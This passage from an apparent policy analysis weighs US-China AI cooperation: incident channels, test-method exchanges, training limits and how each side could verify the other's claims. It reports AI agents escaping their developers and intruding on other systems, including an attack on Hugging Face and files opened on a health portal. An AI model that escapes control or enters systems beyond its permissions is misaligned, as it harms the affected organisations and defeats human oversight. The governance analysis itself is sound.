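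The delay in the second column is realistic. OpenAI took nine days to recognise that its own agents were involved in the attack on Hugging Face, an American company with good reason to cooperate with it. If the victim had been a Chinese ministry, those nine days could have included accusations, retaliation and an emergency meeting of the party leadership.

The actual rules would have covered even less than the table suggests. In California, opening files on a health portal would probably not qualify unless the agent had also deceived its developer. New York's law was not in force, and the EU's duties might not cover a model that a company was still testing.

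The victim therefore needs a way to ask the other government first. Either government should be able to send the technical traces with a question such as "Is this one of yours?" and receive a preliminary answer within a day. The American side could pass the traces to its main developers, each of which can search its own logs in hours once it knows what to look for. The first answer could be "We are still checking", as long as a second one followed.

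Australia's position suggests another change. The strongest models run in two countries but can damage computers in any country. The United States and China could agree to notify any government whose systems an escaped agent has entered, and they could do this without revealing their secrets. This would also address some of developing countries' complaints that the two powers are settling the matter between themselves.

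### Which measures to try first

The possible measures differ in how much both governments want them, how many secrets they would expose, and how easily each side could check the other's compliance. The table lists them roughly from most to least achievable, as they look now.

| Measure | Shared interest | Secrets exposed | Ability to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact points, with regular drills | High | Almost none | Good: call and see who answers |
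| Incident notices and questions | High | Some, about security failures | Partial: the victim has its own logs |
| Exchange of test methods | Fairly high | Few, if the questions stay private | Good for open models, poor for closed ones |
| Action on non-state misuse | High | Some, about suspects and how police found them | Partial: laws and prosecutions are visible |
| Nuclear and military statements | High on nuclear launch, low on other weapons | None from the statement itself | Almost none |
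| Limits on training | Low at present | Many, about chips and data centres | Poor with today's tools |

Action on misuse ranks fairly low among the joint measures, despite the strong shared interest. A general promise to keep models away from terrorists is easy to make, and Beijing and Washington have more or less made one already. Sharing warnings about specific threats would be more useful but harder. If American investigators warned their Chinese counterparts about a group that was trying to build a pathogen with a downloaded model, they might reveal an informant or a surveillance method. The two governments could begin by sharing reports of suspicious orders for synthetic DNA, because a commercial supplier holds that evidence and sharing it would put no spy at risk.

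An exchange of test methods is less urgent than an incident channel but probably easier to keep going. Engineers could meet every few months, whatever the state of the trade talks, and could publish something from each meeting.

Limits on training would do the most to slow a dangerous race, but they are the joint measure least likely to be agreed. Kyle Chan of Brookings told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He also thought that Trump found it easier to approve talks because he was confident in the American lead. That confidence also removes much of Trump's reason to accept a limit, because a country that thinks it is winning a race seldom wants to stop it.

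### What each side could confirm

A country that receives an incident notice can verify only part of it. Chinese investigators could compare the times, network addresses and methods in an American notice with the hospital's records. If these matched, they could be fairly sure that the notice described the real event. But they could not confirm that the event was an accident, because an intelligence agency could stage an escape, steal what it wanted and then send an apologetic notice.

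One partial remedy is a digital fingerprint, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. The code changes if anyone edits the file. On the day of the notice, the company could deposit the fingerprint of its logs with a neutral body, for instance in Singapore. In a later dispute, investigators could confirm that nobody had altered the logs since that day, but not that the logs were complete and accurate to begin with.

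A government cannot directly check whether the other side has reported every incident, but it can estimate how many reports are missing. Suppose that in one year American defenders independently traced ten intrusions to escaped Chinese AI agents, and Beijing had reported eight of them. Washington would have grounds to think that China reports most of its incidents. The estimate would be rough, because the intrusions that defenders catch may also be the ones a developer notices. Such comparisons would still give each side a reason to report honestly, since neither would know which incidents the other had already found.

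Test methods are easiest to check on open-weight models, because American and Chinese teams could download the same model, run the same test and compare their scores. A large difference would mean that at least one team had made a mistake or used a different procedure. Similar scores would confirm that the method works, but not that either government uses it on its own companies' secret models.

Limits on training would be hard to verify. About 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running at full speed would carry out 10^26 operations in roughly 12 days. A training run uses perhaps a third to a half of that speed, so it would take about a month. A satellite can photograph a data centre of that size, and analysts can estimate its power supply from the cooling equipment and electrical connections. But they could not tell from outside whether the chips were training a new model or answering customers'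 questions, which can use just as much electricity.

Inspectors inside a data center could learn more than observers outside it, but the devices that would count a chip's operations are still at an early stage. A company could also spread a training run over several sites or rent chips in a third country. Even an exact count of operations would become a less reliable measure of danger over time, because developers keep finding ways to build equally capable models with less computing.

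Verification of nuclear command systems is even less likely, so a promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons depends on each country's own interest in keeping it. The promise is worth having because that interest is strong.

### Would talks help China catch up, or hold it back?

Some Americans fear that Beijing would use the dialogue to learn how American laboratories work and to win relief from chip controls while promising little. The concern about laboratories applies mainly to techniques that bring out a model's full ability, which American officials could leave out of an exchange of test methods. Beijing would learn from an incident notice that a company had made a security mistake, but not how to train a model.

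The record so far doesn't support the second part, since Washington issued its November chip rule after agreeing to the dialogue. Bessent said afterwards that the understanding on military AI would not affect the competition, according to The Straits Times. If anything, the United States has given up and gained very little through the talks.

The more valuable the dialogue became to Washington, the more leverage Beijing could gain by threatening to end it whenever the United States planned a new restriction. The best protection is to make the dialogue equally valuable to China, so that ending it would also hurt Beijing.

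In China, in turn, the suspicion is that American talk of safety is a polite form of containment. Chinese officials can point to the request for chip controls in Amodei's essay. They can also cite Bessent, who on 20 November called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. As long as the chip controls remain, this suspicion would be justified for a joint limit on training.

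The suspicion applies much less to an incident channel. American companies run the most capable agents, and the escapes that prompted the channel came from an American laboratory, so Washington would probably send more notices than it received in the first years. China would get early warnings about foreign models it has no right to inspect, in exchange for admitting accidents it would often have to explain anyway.

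Both objections assume that the channel will keep working, which is not certain. American and Chinese naval officers have met under a 1998 agreement to prevent accidents at sea and in the air. Beijing suspended these meetings too after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022, and they resumed only in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. In February 2023, during the suspension, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, and the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

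The naval meetings have since resumed. Officers from the two countries met in Shanghai during the week of the Shenzhen summit and agreed on their agenda for 2027. But the two sides had gone 20 months without such meetings, at a time when an accident was more likely than usual. If the AI channel is part of the dialogue, and the dialogue is part of the trade talks, a tariff dispute in January could shut the channel down. The two governments could reduce this risk by agreeing now, in a sentence or two, that their technical duty officers will keep answering even when ministers have stopped meeting.
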